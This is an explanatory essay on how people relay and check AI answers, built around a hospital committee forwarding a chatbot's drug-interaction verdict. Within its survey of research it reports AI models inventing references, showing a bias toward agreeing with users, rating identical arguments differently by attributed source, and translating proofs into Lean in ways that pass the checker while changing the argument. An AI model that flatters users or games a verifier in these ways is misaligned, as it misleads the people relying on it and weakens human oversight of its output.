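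*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers for invented ones. Some references fail to match any known work for ordinary reasons, such as typing errors, so the researchers counted only the increase over the rate before chatbots. They estimated that the four collections they studied would contain 146,932 invented references from 2025 alone. They also checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Reviewers and editors had let most of them through, though a reader might count their approval as further evidence that each reference is real.

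Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) found in *Fabricated citations* that one in 277 biomedical papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 contained at least one fabricated reference, compared with one in 2,828 from 2023. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers. Most of these papers had only one or two such references, which need not undermine their findings.

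These figures count invented references, not how often later authors repeat them, and nobody seems to have a good count of that. Topaz says that other papers already cite some of those in the audit, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only as references in other papers.

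### When different models make the same mistake

An invented reference can also recur without any copying. A paper summarised in Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* argues that models predictably produce the invented reference "Education Governance and Datafication" because it combines real authors, journals and keywords that often appear together. Programmers face a similar problem when models recommend software that does not exist. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), a study of code in the programming language Rust, found that 55% of the invented module names were each produced by more than one model.

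If the five colleagues each ask a different model and all get "safe", nobody has copied anybody, but the models may have learned the same error from similar text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models on thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. On another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, so models with different names are not necessarily independent sources.

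Part of this agreement arises because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this and still found that pairs drawn from 38 models shared more wrong answers than chance would predict. They also measured how similarly two models write by how much space a compression program saves when it stores their texts together. The pairs that wrote most differently had about half as much excess agreement as the pairs that wrote most alike.

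In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) calculated how much shared errors reduce the information in a vote. They asked models to choose the better of two responses and measured the correlation between the models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. If n models have an average correlation of r, their votes provide roughly as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes. Ten judges built from five small models had a correlation of 0.21, so their votes provided as much information as about 3.5 independent votes. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right more than 90% of the time, but their correlation was 0.56, which reduced their three votes to the equivalent of 1.4.

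Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, gives a more favourable account of agreement. Liu had models from different companies solve each problem separately and took the most common answer. The models mostly gave different answers when they were wrong and the same answer when they were right. On 60 problems from a mathematics competition, they never all gave the same wrong answer. They did so on 3% of graduate-level science questions and on 14% of questions in a broad test with up to ten options, where fewer wrong answers are possible.

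The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the questions differ in how many wrong answers they allow. A competition problem has many possible wrong answers, so two models that both fail will seldom give the same one. "Are these drugs safe together?" has only one wrong answer, so any two models that get it wrong must agree. The committee would learn more by asking each model for details that could differ, such as how the drugs interact and at what dose.

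Suppose the first model is right about drug pairs 90% of the time and a second model also answers "safe". The table starts from even odds and uses the correlations that Hossain and colleagues measured, which may not hold for pharmacology.

| Second model | Its accuracy | Error correlation | Likelihood ratio of the two answers | Probability that the drugs are safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 9 | 90% |
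| Equally good, with unrelated errors | 90% | 0 | 81 | 99% |
| Equally good, from another leading company | 90% | 0.56 | 14 | 93% |
| Much weaker open model | 66% | 0.07 | 14 | 93% |

The second leading model adds about as much as the colleague who knew a little pharmacology. The much weaker model adds almost as much, because its errors are only weakly related to the first model's. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found a related benefit from using different models to review code and documents. One review by the original model in a fresh session plus one by a different model caught more errors than two fresh reviews by the original.

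Disagreement between the two leading models would be more informative. On these figures, they would disagree on only about 8% of drug pairs, but a disagreement would return the committee to even odds. Someone who knows no pharmacology can still notice that one answer is "safe" and the other is "unsafe".

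## Whether a false claim can be withdrawn

Supporters of the labelling view can add that an honest relayer's mistakes need not last. If a pharmacist discovers a month later that the two drugs are dangerous together, the administrator can write to the committee again to say that the AI's answer was wrong. This undoes the first email's effect only if the correction reaches the people who heard the claim and they stop relying on it. Psychologists have found that information often keeps shaping people's judgments after they learn that it is false, which they call the *continued influence effect*.

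### The warehouse fire

Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published the best-known experiment on this effect in 1994. Participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire that may have started with a short circuit in a closet. One message said the closet had contained carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said it had been empty. A control group learned from the start that it was empty. Both groups remembered the story about equally well, but people who had read about the paint and gas used them more often to explain the fire. The difference was 1.52 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment.

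Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking*, repeated the experiment online with 44 French speakers. For each of six questions about the fire, participants divided ten points among four possible answers. People who had read the false message and its correction gave 21.7 of their 60 points to answers involving the paint and gas. The control group gave 15.8, about what an even split would give. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations, less than half that in the original experiment.

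Some of this influence may come from merely reading about paint and gas. In two experiments reported in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2018), the control group read that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas had been empty. That group later mentioned them as often as people who had first read the false claim.

### Why a corrected claim keeps its influence

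One explanation is that people build a mental account of what happened, and a correction can leave a gap in it. Without the paint and gas, nothing explains the explosions. People find such gaps uncomfortable and may prefer a complete account with an error to an incomplete one.

Another explanation is that people who read a correction don't erase the original claim from memory, so the two compete. The claim comes to mind automatically when something prompts it, while the correction takes effort to retrieve. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) notes that a corrected claim can still influence people who remember the correction well. The memory explanation is consistent with this, because people who could state the correction if asked may not think of it while answering a different question.

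The two explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. If the problem is a gap, a correction should include something to fill it, and if the problem is retrieval, repeating the correction should help.

The size of the gap left for the committee depends on what the administrator can say. If the administrator can tell the committee that the drugs are dangerous together, almost no gap remains, because the committee has an answer to its question. The question stays open if the administrator can say only that the AI's answer was unreliable and ask the committee to disregard it.

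### How much influence remains

The influence that a false claim keeps after it is corrected is small on average. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a correlation with a magnitude of 0.05, equivalent to about a tenth of a standard deviation. The result was only just statistically significant.

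Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, combined 65 attempts to correct misinformation and found a moderate average effect on belief, a correlation of 0.35. The correlation was 0.48 for false claims that researchers had made up for an experiment, but only 0.14 for claims already circulating. It was 0.27 for health and 0.15 for politics.

Researchers disagree about how to read such averages. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* cites a meta-analysis in which corrections of scientific misinformation had no significant effect overall. Butler and colleagues disputed that result, and Chan and Albarracin (2025), who conducted the meta-analysis, replied in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, objects to the method itself because meta-analyses almost always include badly designed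 studies. He considers an average effect merely "evidence that there are numbers". Since results range from almost nothing to 1.52 standard deviations, the committee would learn more from the conditions under which corrections work than from any average.

### What makes a correction work

Some of Johnson and Seifert's participants also read that the fire was probably arson, which explained it without the paint and gas. An alternative like this usually reduces people's reliance on the false claim more than a retraction alone. According to *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, corrections that include an explanation work better than those that only say a claim is false, and the explanation should be about as relevant and complex as the claim it replaces. When Connor Desai and Reimers tested the arson story on 78 people, both types of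 correction helped, but the groups were too small to show whether the alternative added anything.

A consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, also recommends explaining in detail why the claim is wrong. It reports that a correction's tone makes little difference, and that corrections worked equally well whether they seemed to come from an algorithm or another user.

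The administrator, who knows no pharmacology, can say that the answer was wrong but not why, which is the weakest kind of correction. A pharmacist could add that one drug slows the breakdown of the other, which then builds up in the blood, and suggest a substitute.

The administrator should still send the correction, since Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the misinformation. They also found that corrections are less effective after a delay, after people have heard the claim several times, or when people attribute it to a credible source. All three conditions become more likely as people pass a claim on. Doctors who read that "Pharmacy confirmed" the combination will be harder to correct than committee members who remember that the answer came from a chatbot. Relayers who keep the note attached to the claim may therefore make the claim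 easier to withdraw.

A false claim may also be easier to withdraw if it is favourable. In *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, corrections reduced the persuasive effects of favourable and unfavourable misinformation by the same amount. This removed the effect of the favourable misinformation but not of the unfavourable, which had affected attitudes more to begin with. "Safe at standard doses" is a favourable claim, so it may be easier to undo than a false alarm about a drug.

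Later experiments have mostly failed to reproduce the *backfire* effect people once worried about, in which a correction leaves recipients more convinced of the false claim than before. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* tested whether a correction can backfire by introducing a false claim to people who had never heard it. Researchers measured reliance on the claim immediately and after a delay, and found no consistent backfire. An administrator who is unsure who has heard a false claim can therefore reasonably send the correction to people who may not have heard it.

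### Deepfake confessions

A warning before a claim might seem safer than a later correction, because it reaches people before they can accept the claim. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered videos of people doing or saying things they never did.

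In the first experiment, 175 Americans read about John Carter, a fictional local official. Seventy-five of them then read a warning that the video they were about to see "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". In the deepfake, which appeared to be filmed secretly in a bar, Carter admits to taking a bribe. The other 100 saw a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words. All of them rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning it was impossible to say.

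The second experiment, with 275 Americans, added a general warning that deepfakes exist. It also added groups who saw the deepfake without a warning and groups who saw a real recording of an actor reading the same script. The third, with 223 people in the UK, used a different story, in which a fictional vegan influencer confesses that someone saw her eating meat.

| Average rating of guilt | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
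|---|---|---|---|
| Real video, no warning | – | 2.18 | 2.00 |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 0.87 | 0.62 | 1.04 |
| Deepfake, warned viewers who thought it was fake | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Confession drowned out | −0.40 | −0.29 | – |

In the second experiment, people who saw the deepfake without a warning gave an average rating of 2.14, so the specific warning removed about 60% of the video's effect. But warned viewers still thought Carter guiltier than people who had not heard the confession, by 0.96 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.60 in the second.

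Disbelief in the warning does not explain this. Among warned viewers who said the video was a deepfake, 54%, 45% and 50% in the three experiments still relied on it to conclude that the person was guilty. The 45% includes people who saw only the general warning. In the first two experiments, only 12% and 10% of those who could not hear the confession concluded guilt from the video. The third experiment had no group without a confession, so it shows only that warned viewers leaned towards guilt.

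There are two reasons for caution. Some of the people counted as believing the warning seem to have thought only that the video was "maybe" a deepfake, and they could reasonably give the confession a little weight. Clark and Lewandowsky also point out that participants were judging a fictional man in a fictional deepfake. Some may have treated the confession as part of the story, much as a cinema audience accepts that a character is a murderer. The researchers saw no sign of this in participants' written explanations but say they cannot rule it out.

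Larger experiments have found the same pattern. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,500 UK participants read about a hit-and-run accident. Most then saw a deepfake witness accuse a fictional politician of being the driver. A deepfake warning lowered ratings of the politician's guilt, but they stayed higher than among people who saw no video. In the second experiment, a warning and an introduction describing the witness as a convicted fraudster together removed only about half of the video's effect. The researchers suggest that the accusation filled a gap in the story, which offered no other suspect.

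*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study of more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults. Michael Hameleers and colleagues showed some of them deepfakes of Nancy Pelosi or the Dutch politician Sybrand Buma. Viewers mostly found the videos hard to believe but thought less of the politicians anyway. Fact-checks made viewers believe the videos even less but did not repair the politicians' reputations. The damage had largely faded by the end of the week.

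### From video to text

A filmed confession is more vivid than a sentence in an email, and many people trust what they seem to see for themselves. So the committee can learn little from the size of these effects. But text can clearly go on influencing people after a correction, since the warehouse-fire messages were text.

The closest evidence comes from Spearing and colleagues' second experiment on warnings about AI, which used the misleading ChatGPT article on trickle-down economics. After reading the article, some participants saw a 77-word correction, which said fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading and summarised the main criticisms of the theory. The correction reduced agreement with the article's claims by 0.36 standard deviations. Only readers who had also read a warning about AI beforehand ended up statistically indistinguishable from people who had never seen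 the misleading arguments.

This somewhat supports the labelling view, since a note that has little effect alone might make a later correction more effective. But that warning was a 301-word explanation, while the administrator's note is only a few words long and includes no reasons.

The administrator's note also differs from a deepfake warning in what people should conclude from it. A fabricated video is no evidence of guilt, so people who are still influenced by it are making a mistake. An unchecked answer from a fairly reliable model is some evidence that the drugs are safe, so committee members who become somewhat more confident after reading it are not necessarily making a mistake. They would be making one if the answer still influenced them after they learned it was wrong.

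### Who receives the correction

A correction can help only the people it reaches. In science, a journal can formally withdraw a claim by retracting the paper, yet researchers go on citing retracted papers, often without mentioning the retraction. Copies saved before the retraction carry no notice, and an author who takes a reference from another paper's list may never look at the journal's page. Someone also has to start the retraction, and publishers have seldom done so for the biomedical papers with fabricated references.

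On social platforms, the main difficulty is speed, because people share a post while fact-checkers are still investigating it. Suppose half of a post's eventual audience sees it in the first six hours, and half of those remaining see it in each six hours after that. A correction attached after a day would miss the 94% who had already seen the post, unless the platform notified them.

Chatbots can also keep spreading a false claim after someone has corrected it. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online, including AI-generated images and stories about wars and royal quarrels. Multiple models repeated misinformation, both before and after the charity published its own articles on the subject. So publishing a correction does not ensure that a model will find it or give it enough weight.

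Another test that month had better results. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, questioned chatbots about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. The two tests may have had different results because state propaganda tends to attract many rebuttals, while a new fake image may have only one.

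A hospital's internal correction would not reach a public chatbot. A committee member who missed the administrator's second email and asked the model again could easily get "safe" a second time and take it as confirmation. Even if the developer fixed the model, the answers people had already copied into emails and minutes would not change.

### Keeping the source

If a model's developer announces that a particular version gave wrong answers about drug interactions, a relayer who saved the conversation, the model's name and a list of recipients can check whether the answer is affected and write to everyone on the list. A relayer who pasted "safe at standard doses" into a document and kept no records may not remember that the claim came from a model, and would then have no reason to connect the announcement with it.

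Good records cover only the people who were told first. If ten committee members each told two colleagues, and each of those told two more, 70 people have heard the claim and the administrator knows of ten. If the administrator corrects all ten, and everyone who receives the correction passes it on to half the people they told, it reaches 30 of the 70, or 43%. The real figure could well be lower, since people may feel less need to forward a correction than to share a useful answer.

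People further along the chain may also fail to recognise the correction. Doctors who believe that the pharmacy approved the combination could read "the AI answer I forwarded in March was wrong" and not realise that it concerns the same claim. The correction should therefore state what was wrong: "These two drugs are not safe together, whatever you may have heard." This works even for people who have lost track of the source, and the hospital could send it to every doctor who might prescribe the drugs. Someone who posted the model's answer on a public forum would have no list of people to send a correction to.

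## What a non-expert can check

So far the administrator has forwarded the model's answer without checking anything. On all three views, a check could make the email more valuable. On the answerability view, the administrator could at least answer for the check. On the instrument view, an answer that has passed a check is better evidence than an unchecked one. The administrator could also write a more informative label, such as "I opened the article it cites, and the article does say this". How much a check helps depends on what someone who knows no pharmacology can find out.

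### Five kinds of evidence about experts

Goldman was mainly interested in a layperson who hears two experts disagree and cannot judge the subject. He thinks laypeople can sometimes do better than the "blind" trust in experts that the philosopher John Hardwig described, and lists five kinds of evidence they might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other assessments by people who know the field, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

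Most steps in an expert's argument are *esoteric*: only specialists can tell whether they are true. A layperson can therefore rarely judge the argument itself, but may be able to judge how well someone argues. If one expert answers every objection and the other does not, a likely explanation is that the first knows more. Goldman calls this *indirect* justification, whereas a listener who can assess the argument's premises and logic has *direct* justification. He is cautious about indirect justification because a quick, smooth reply may show that an expert has already thought about the objection, or only that the speaker is a skilled debater or a well-coached witness.

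Evidence of a source's interests is often easier to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Laypeople can often use them because an answer that only experts can give in advance often becomes obvious later. Few people in 2000 could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. Similarly, a driver can see that a car starts after a repair. A doctor who repeatedly picks a medicine that works, out of tens of thousands, is unlikely to be guessing. A model that chooses only between "safe" and "unsafe" is more likely to be right by chance, so it needs a much longer run of successes before luck is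 implausible.

### When the expert is a language model

Indirect justification is least reliable when the expert is a model. A person who can discuss drug metabolism without hesitation has probably studied it, because that fluency is hard to fake. A model can be just as fluent when it is wrong, as the invented finding in Illingworth's paper showed. It can also answer almost any objection, and will usually argue the opposite side equally well if asked, so its winning an argument is little evidence that it is right.

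Agreement from other models is worth less than it seems, because models share errors. A pharmacist's agreement is worth as much as ever.

Credentials are harder to interpret. A licensing examination tests a small sample of what a doctor knows, but patients can assume that a doctor who passes usually knows much of the rest. That assumption is weaker for a model, which may answer one version of a question correctly and get another wrong. Approval from the hospital's pharmacy for this use would be a better credential than a high examination score.

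The company that sells a model, unlike the model itself, earns money from its answers, which is a reason to prefer test results from somebody else. Models are also biased toward agreeing with users, and the administrator can reduce this bias by asking a neutral question.

Of the ways a non-expert can check a human expert, looking at track records carries over best to AI. Testers can ask a model thousands of questions with known answers, far more than a doctor would agree to answer. A chatbot's user may be able to find published test results within minutes, whereas jurors, as Goldman points out, cannot look up the records of the expert witnesses in front of them.

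### The objection from trespassing

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that laypeople cannot use these tests in the way Goldman hopes. Experts engage in *epistemic trespassing* when they pass judgment on questions in someone else's field, as when a specialist in the evolution of viruses decides whether lockdowns did more good than harm. Such judgments tend to be unreliable even though the experts are highly trained. Levy thinks that laypeople who apply Goldman's tests to a live dispute have to make the same kind of judgment with less training, so their results should be at least as unreliable.

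Agreement among experts counts as evidence only if they are independent enough of one another. A non-expert can't easily judge this, because all scientists depend on colleagues, and it takes a glaciologist to say how far glaciologists should defer to other fields. In disputes about climate change, both sides can cite people with excellent credentials, and each accuses the other of being influenced by money. Even track records can mislead. A driver can tell that the new brake pads work but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Similarly, if the harm from a drug combination is rare or slow, doctors at the hospital could prescribe it for months without noticing that the model was wrong.

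Levy does not deny that people use these tests or that the tests often help. On his account, the tests extend trust that people already have. Someone who trusts a university, for example, will trust its graduates. People who trust the wrong institutions will believe the wrong experts, even if they apply the same tests conscientiously.

Levy mainly has in mind long-running disputes in which well-funded groups imitate expertise. Nobody is trying to deceive the administrator about the two drugs, and the administrator already has trustworthy sources to start from, such as the hospital's pharmacy and its standard drug reference. Levy also argues from an analogy with trespassing experts and doesn't measure how often laypeople go wrong. But the objection shows which checks to avoid. The administrator is competent to compare a quotation with its source, but would be trespassing by weighing up two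 pharmacological arguments.

### Four checks the administrator could make

A non-expert can open the cited source. Illingworth asks the model for the original source of every claim worth repeating and the exact sentence that supports it, and tells the model to mark anything it cannot source as unverified. The model could invent both the source and the sentence, so Illingworth then opens the source. This takes about two minutes, or perhaps ten if Illingworth also reads some of the surrounding text.

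Suppose 98% of true answers and 70% of false ones pass this check when the administrator does it. A few true answers fail because the model cites the wrong article, and many false ones pass because a real article contains similar wording. For example, an article might report "no interaction" from a trial that tested only healthy young volunteers. The administrator would see that the words match, but a pharmacist would see that the trial is weak evidence about elderly patients with failing kidneys. Dividing 0.98 by 0.70 gives a likelihood ratio of 1.4. If the committee was 90% sure after the model's answer, a pass raises its odds from 9:1 to 12.6:1, or about 93%.

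A failed check is much more informative than a passed one. Only 2% of true answers fail, compared with 30% of false ones, so a failure cuts the odds that the answer is true to 0.6 to 1, or about 38%. On these figures, only about one answer in twenty would fail, but those failures are the main reason the check is worth two minutes.

**Asking the same question again.** The administrator should ask again in a new conversation, where the model cannot see its first answer. If 95% of true answers and 60% of false ones were repeated, a matching answer would also raise the probability that the first answer is true to about 93%, and a conflicting one would lower it to 53%. The table compares these checks with a review by a pharmacist who would approve 98% of true answers and 5% of false ones. All the rates are assumptions.

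| Check | True answers that pass | False answers that pass | Probability of "safe" after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the source | 98% | 70% | 93% | 38% |
| Asking again | 95% | 60% | 93% | 53% |
| Pharmacist's review | 98% | 5% | 99% | 16% |

An answer that passed both of the administrator's checks would have a 95% chance of being correct if each check missed errors independently of the other. The real figure is probably lower, because a common misconception could easily pass both.

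**Asking for the opposing case.** The administrator could ask for the best reasons to think that the drugs are dangerous together. A model will probably find some whether the drugs are dangerous or not, so the existence of an opposing case is hardly evidence. It is useful if it contains something specific to look up or to show a pharmacist, such as a named enzyme or a group of patients at risk. (Researchers have also had models debate each other in front of a judge, which is a more structured version of this idea.)

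A non-expert who decides which case is stronger would be trespassing, and if they ask another model to decide, its answer may depend on who made each argument. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, describes a preregistered study in which AI systems rated identical arguments that the researcher attributed to different sources. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument an average of 0.359 out of 1 when it was attributed to the anti-war group CODEPINK, and 0.639 when it was attributed to College Republicans. A civil-rights argument got about the same rating under both names, and some of the other systems showed little effect. Loi thinks a speaker's identity can be good evidence about a claim nobody can verify, but that models should keep it separate from the strength of the argument. An administrator who wants a model's opinion of two arguments should therefore leave out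 who made them, especially if one came from a senior expert such as the chief pharmacist.

**Looking up measured accuracy.** This could help more than the other three checks. In the earlier example where the committee didn't know the model's record, the model's answer raised the committee's confidence only to 70%. A good test on drug interactions could raise that to 90%, or return it to 50% by showing that the model was only guessing. The administrator can read the result without knowing pharmacology, but has to find a test of the right model on similar questions and trust whoever wrote the answer key. The result also needs to show how often the model calls harmful drug pairs "safe".

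### What a proof checker certifies

In mathematics, people can sometimes do far better than this without following the argument. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs. A program called the *kernel* checks that every step follows from the definitions, a few basic axioms and what came before, and it rejects the proof if any step does not, however fluent the writing. Anyone can run the check, just as someone with a poor grasp of curl's code can run a reproducer. If Lean accepts the proof, they have very good reason to believe the formal statement.

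Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, believes results that Lean has verified but is not entirely comfortable doing so. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Friedman calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and denies knowing that the results are true before studying them. On the instrument view, that standard is too high. Lean is an instrument with an excellent record, and few people who rely on a thermometer could explain how it works either. But Lean is not infallible. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to interpreting such claims, mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, an error that could let it accept a proof of something false. Running a proof through several kernels reduces this risk.

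A more ordinary danger is that the formal statement differs from the headline claim. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately replaced this condition with a requirement that the sum of the two primes minus the even number equal zero, using a kind of subtraction in which taking a larger number from a smaller one gives zero. The primes 3 and 3 then met the requirement for every even number from 6 upwards, since 6 minus 20, for example, counts as zero. The proof passed all six kernel checks, although 3 and 3 add up to only one of the 999,998 even numbers Karazoupis examined. Someone with no training in number theory could have found the trick by trying the number 20, but only if they had thought to look at the formal statement.

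Mismatches also arise without trickery. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to a passage from Xena's guide that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, there are 290 theorems with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code proved the conjecture, but a relayer who wrote "Lech's conjecture, checked in Lean" would be wrongly claiming that it did.

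The written proof may also differ from the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean succeeds if Lean accepts the result, even if the system has changed the argument. They show that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written one. If the theorem itself is correctly translated, the mismatch need not worry a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to learn why from the paper.

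A relayer can do some of the remaining checks mechanically, such as searching the code for extra axioms or for "sorry", the keyword that makes Lean accept a step without proof. Someone who can read Lean and knows the subject has to compare the formal statement with the headline. That person has much less to read than a referee would, because they need to study only the statement and the definitions it uses, not the proof.

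### What a theorem implies

The next problem is working out what follows from a result. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow discussed an example in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The problem 3-SAT asks whether some choice of "true" or "false" for each variable satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is the claim that, for some number c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least about 2^(cn) steps for n variables. In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm whose running time is roughly 2^(n × log log n / √(log n)), ignoring constant factors in the exponent. The hypothesis is false if this algorithm works, because log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn, however small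 c is.

Fortnow had not verified the proof but had good reasons to consider the hypothesis "toast". OpenAI had supplied a Lean proof, Anthropic had released a paper of its own, and two researchers, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, had posted simpler proofs. By Goldman's standard, the simpler proofs add evidence because people who rework an argument have a good chance of noticing a mistake in it. Fortnow also notes that the Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than the paper, so anyone who described the paper's exact running time as "checked in Lean" would be wrong.

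The result matters less for practical computing than a newcomer might think. With logarithms to base 2 and constants ignored, log log n / √(log n) equals 1 for 65,536 variables and is still one half when the number of variables has 78 digits. The algorithm also gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because rewriting that problem as 3-SAT adds too many variables. Researchers had used the hypothesis to show that many other problems are hard. As Fortnow points out, those problems may still be hard, but the hypothesis can no longer be used to support that conclusion. Someone relaying the result could quote the theorem perfectly and still get any of these points wrong, and checking the Lean code would not reveal the mistake.

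In November, Anthropic's results on lattice cryptography raised a more urgent question of this kind. Lattice systems are a leading type of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and the results included a new quantum attack on some of them. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, the attack did not break the new American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Someone could easily have concluded that it did. Against these standards, the attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. It would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even against their smallest versions.

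The panel explains that the attack's advantage appears as one parameter, n, grows. The standards keep n fixed at 256 and increase security by changing a different parameter. A proof checker can confirm how the running time grows with n, but only someone who knows how the standards are built can see why that growth does not break them. The panel expects the attack to improve and still recommends continuing the move to post-quantum systems, because a delay would prolong reliance on older systems that a quantum computer could break more easily. An organisation that heard "AI has broken lattice encryption" and stopped its upgrade would have made itself less safe. The cryptographers also used AI models to help estimate the computing resources the attack would need, but unlike the administrator, they could judge the output.

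### Accepting a proof without understanding it

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can solve major problems but regard solutions as a means to "conceptual understanding and insight". When people solved a famous problem, the solution was a sure sign of new ideas, which others then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that a rapid supply of true-or-false verdicts will leave no time to discuss and simplify ideas in this way.

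Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that standards of proof and understanding have always changed. Mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, though its proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one of them can fully absorb. Nguyen expects groups of people to interpret AI proofs in the same way. This is a good defence of accepting such proofs, but it depends on people still doing the interpreting, and the medallists worry that they won't.

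On the preprint site Hexagon, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) has two separate labels, "Primarily AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: some parts". Readers can believe the theorem because its formal proof was checked in Lean. From the second label, they also learn that they may have trouble finding a person who can explain all of it, which neither the first label nor the Lean check would show.

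The administrator cannot check "safe at standard doses" with the proof checker Lean, because the answer depends on what happens in patients as well as on logic. Even if an equally reliable checker existed for drugs, it would certify only the claim it was given. If a doctor later asks about a patient who also takes a third drug, the committee will need someone who understands why the first two were safe.

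## Human reviewers required by law or employers

Many organisations try to avoid situations like the committee's by requiring a person to approve AI output before anyone acts on it. Spatola writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) that this safeguard is quickly becoming the default in American plans for AI in government. Suppose the hospital adopts a similar rule that nobody may use an AI system's answer about drugs until a named employee has signed it.

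How strongly a reviewer's signature supports an AI's answer depends on how often the reviewer rejects wrong answers. A reviewer who signs everything is a non-discriminating reflector, and their approval adds no evidence that an answer is right. If a reviewer approves every right answer and 60% of the wrong ones, approval has a likelihood ratio of about 1.7, meaning it multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 1.7. If the reviewer approves only 5% of the wrong ones, the ratio is 20.

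The administrator could open a cited source but would otherwise have to sign with little way of checking the answer. A pharmacist could do much better, though perhaps not if the hospital expected a hundred signatures an hour, which would leave 36 seconds for each answer. A pharmacist who has the time but gets into trouble for delaying decisions may also sign whatever arrives. In each of these cases, the reviewer mostly just passes on the AI's answer with a signature added.

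### What the rules require

The best-known rule of this kind is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps employers choose whom to hire. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, two competent people must usually confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

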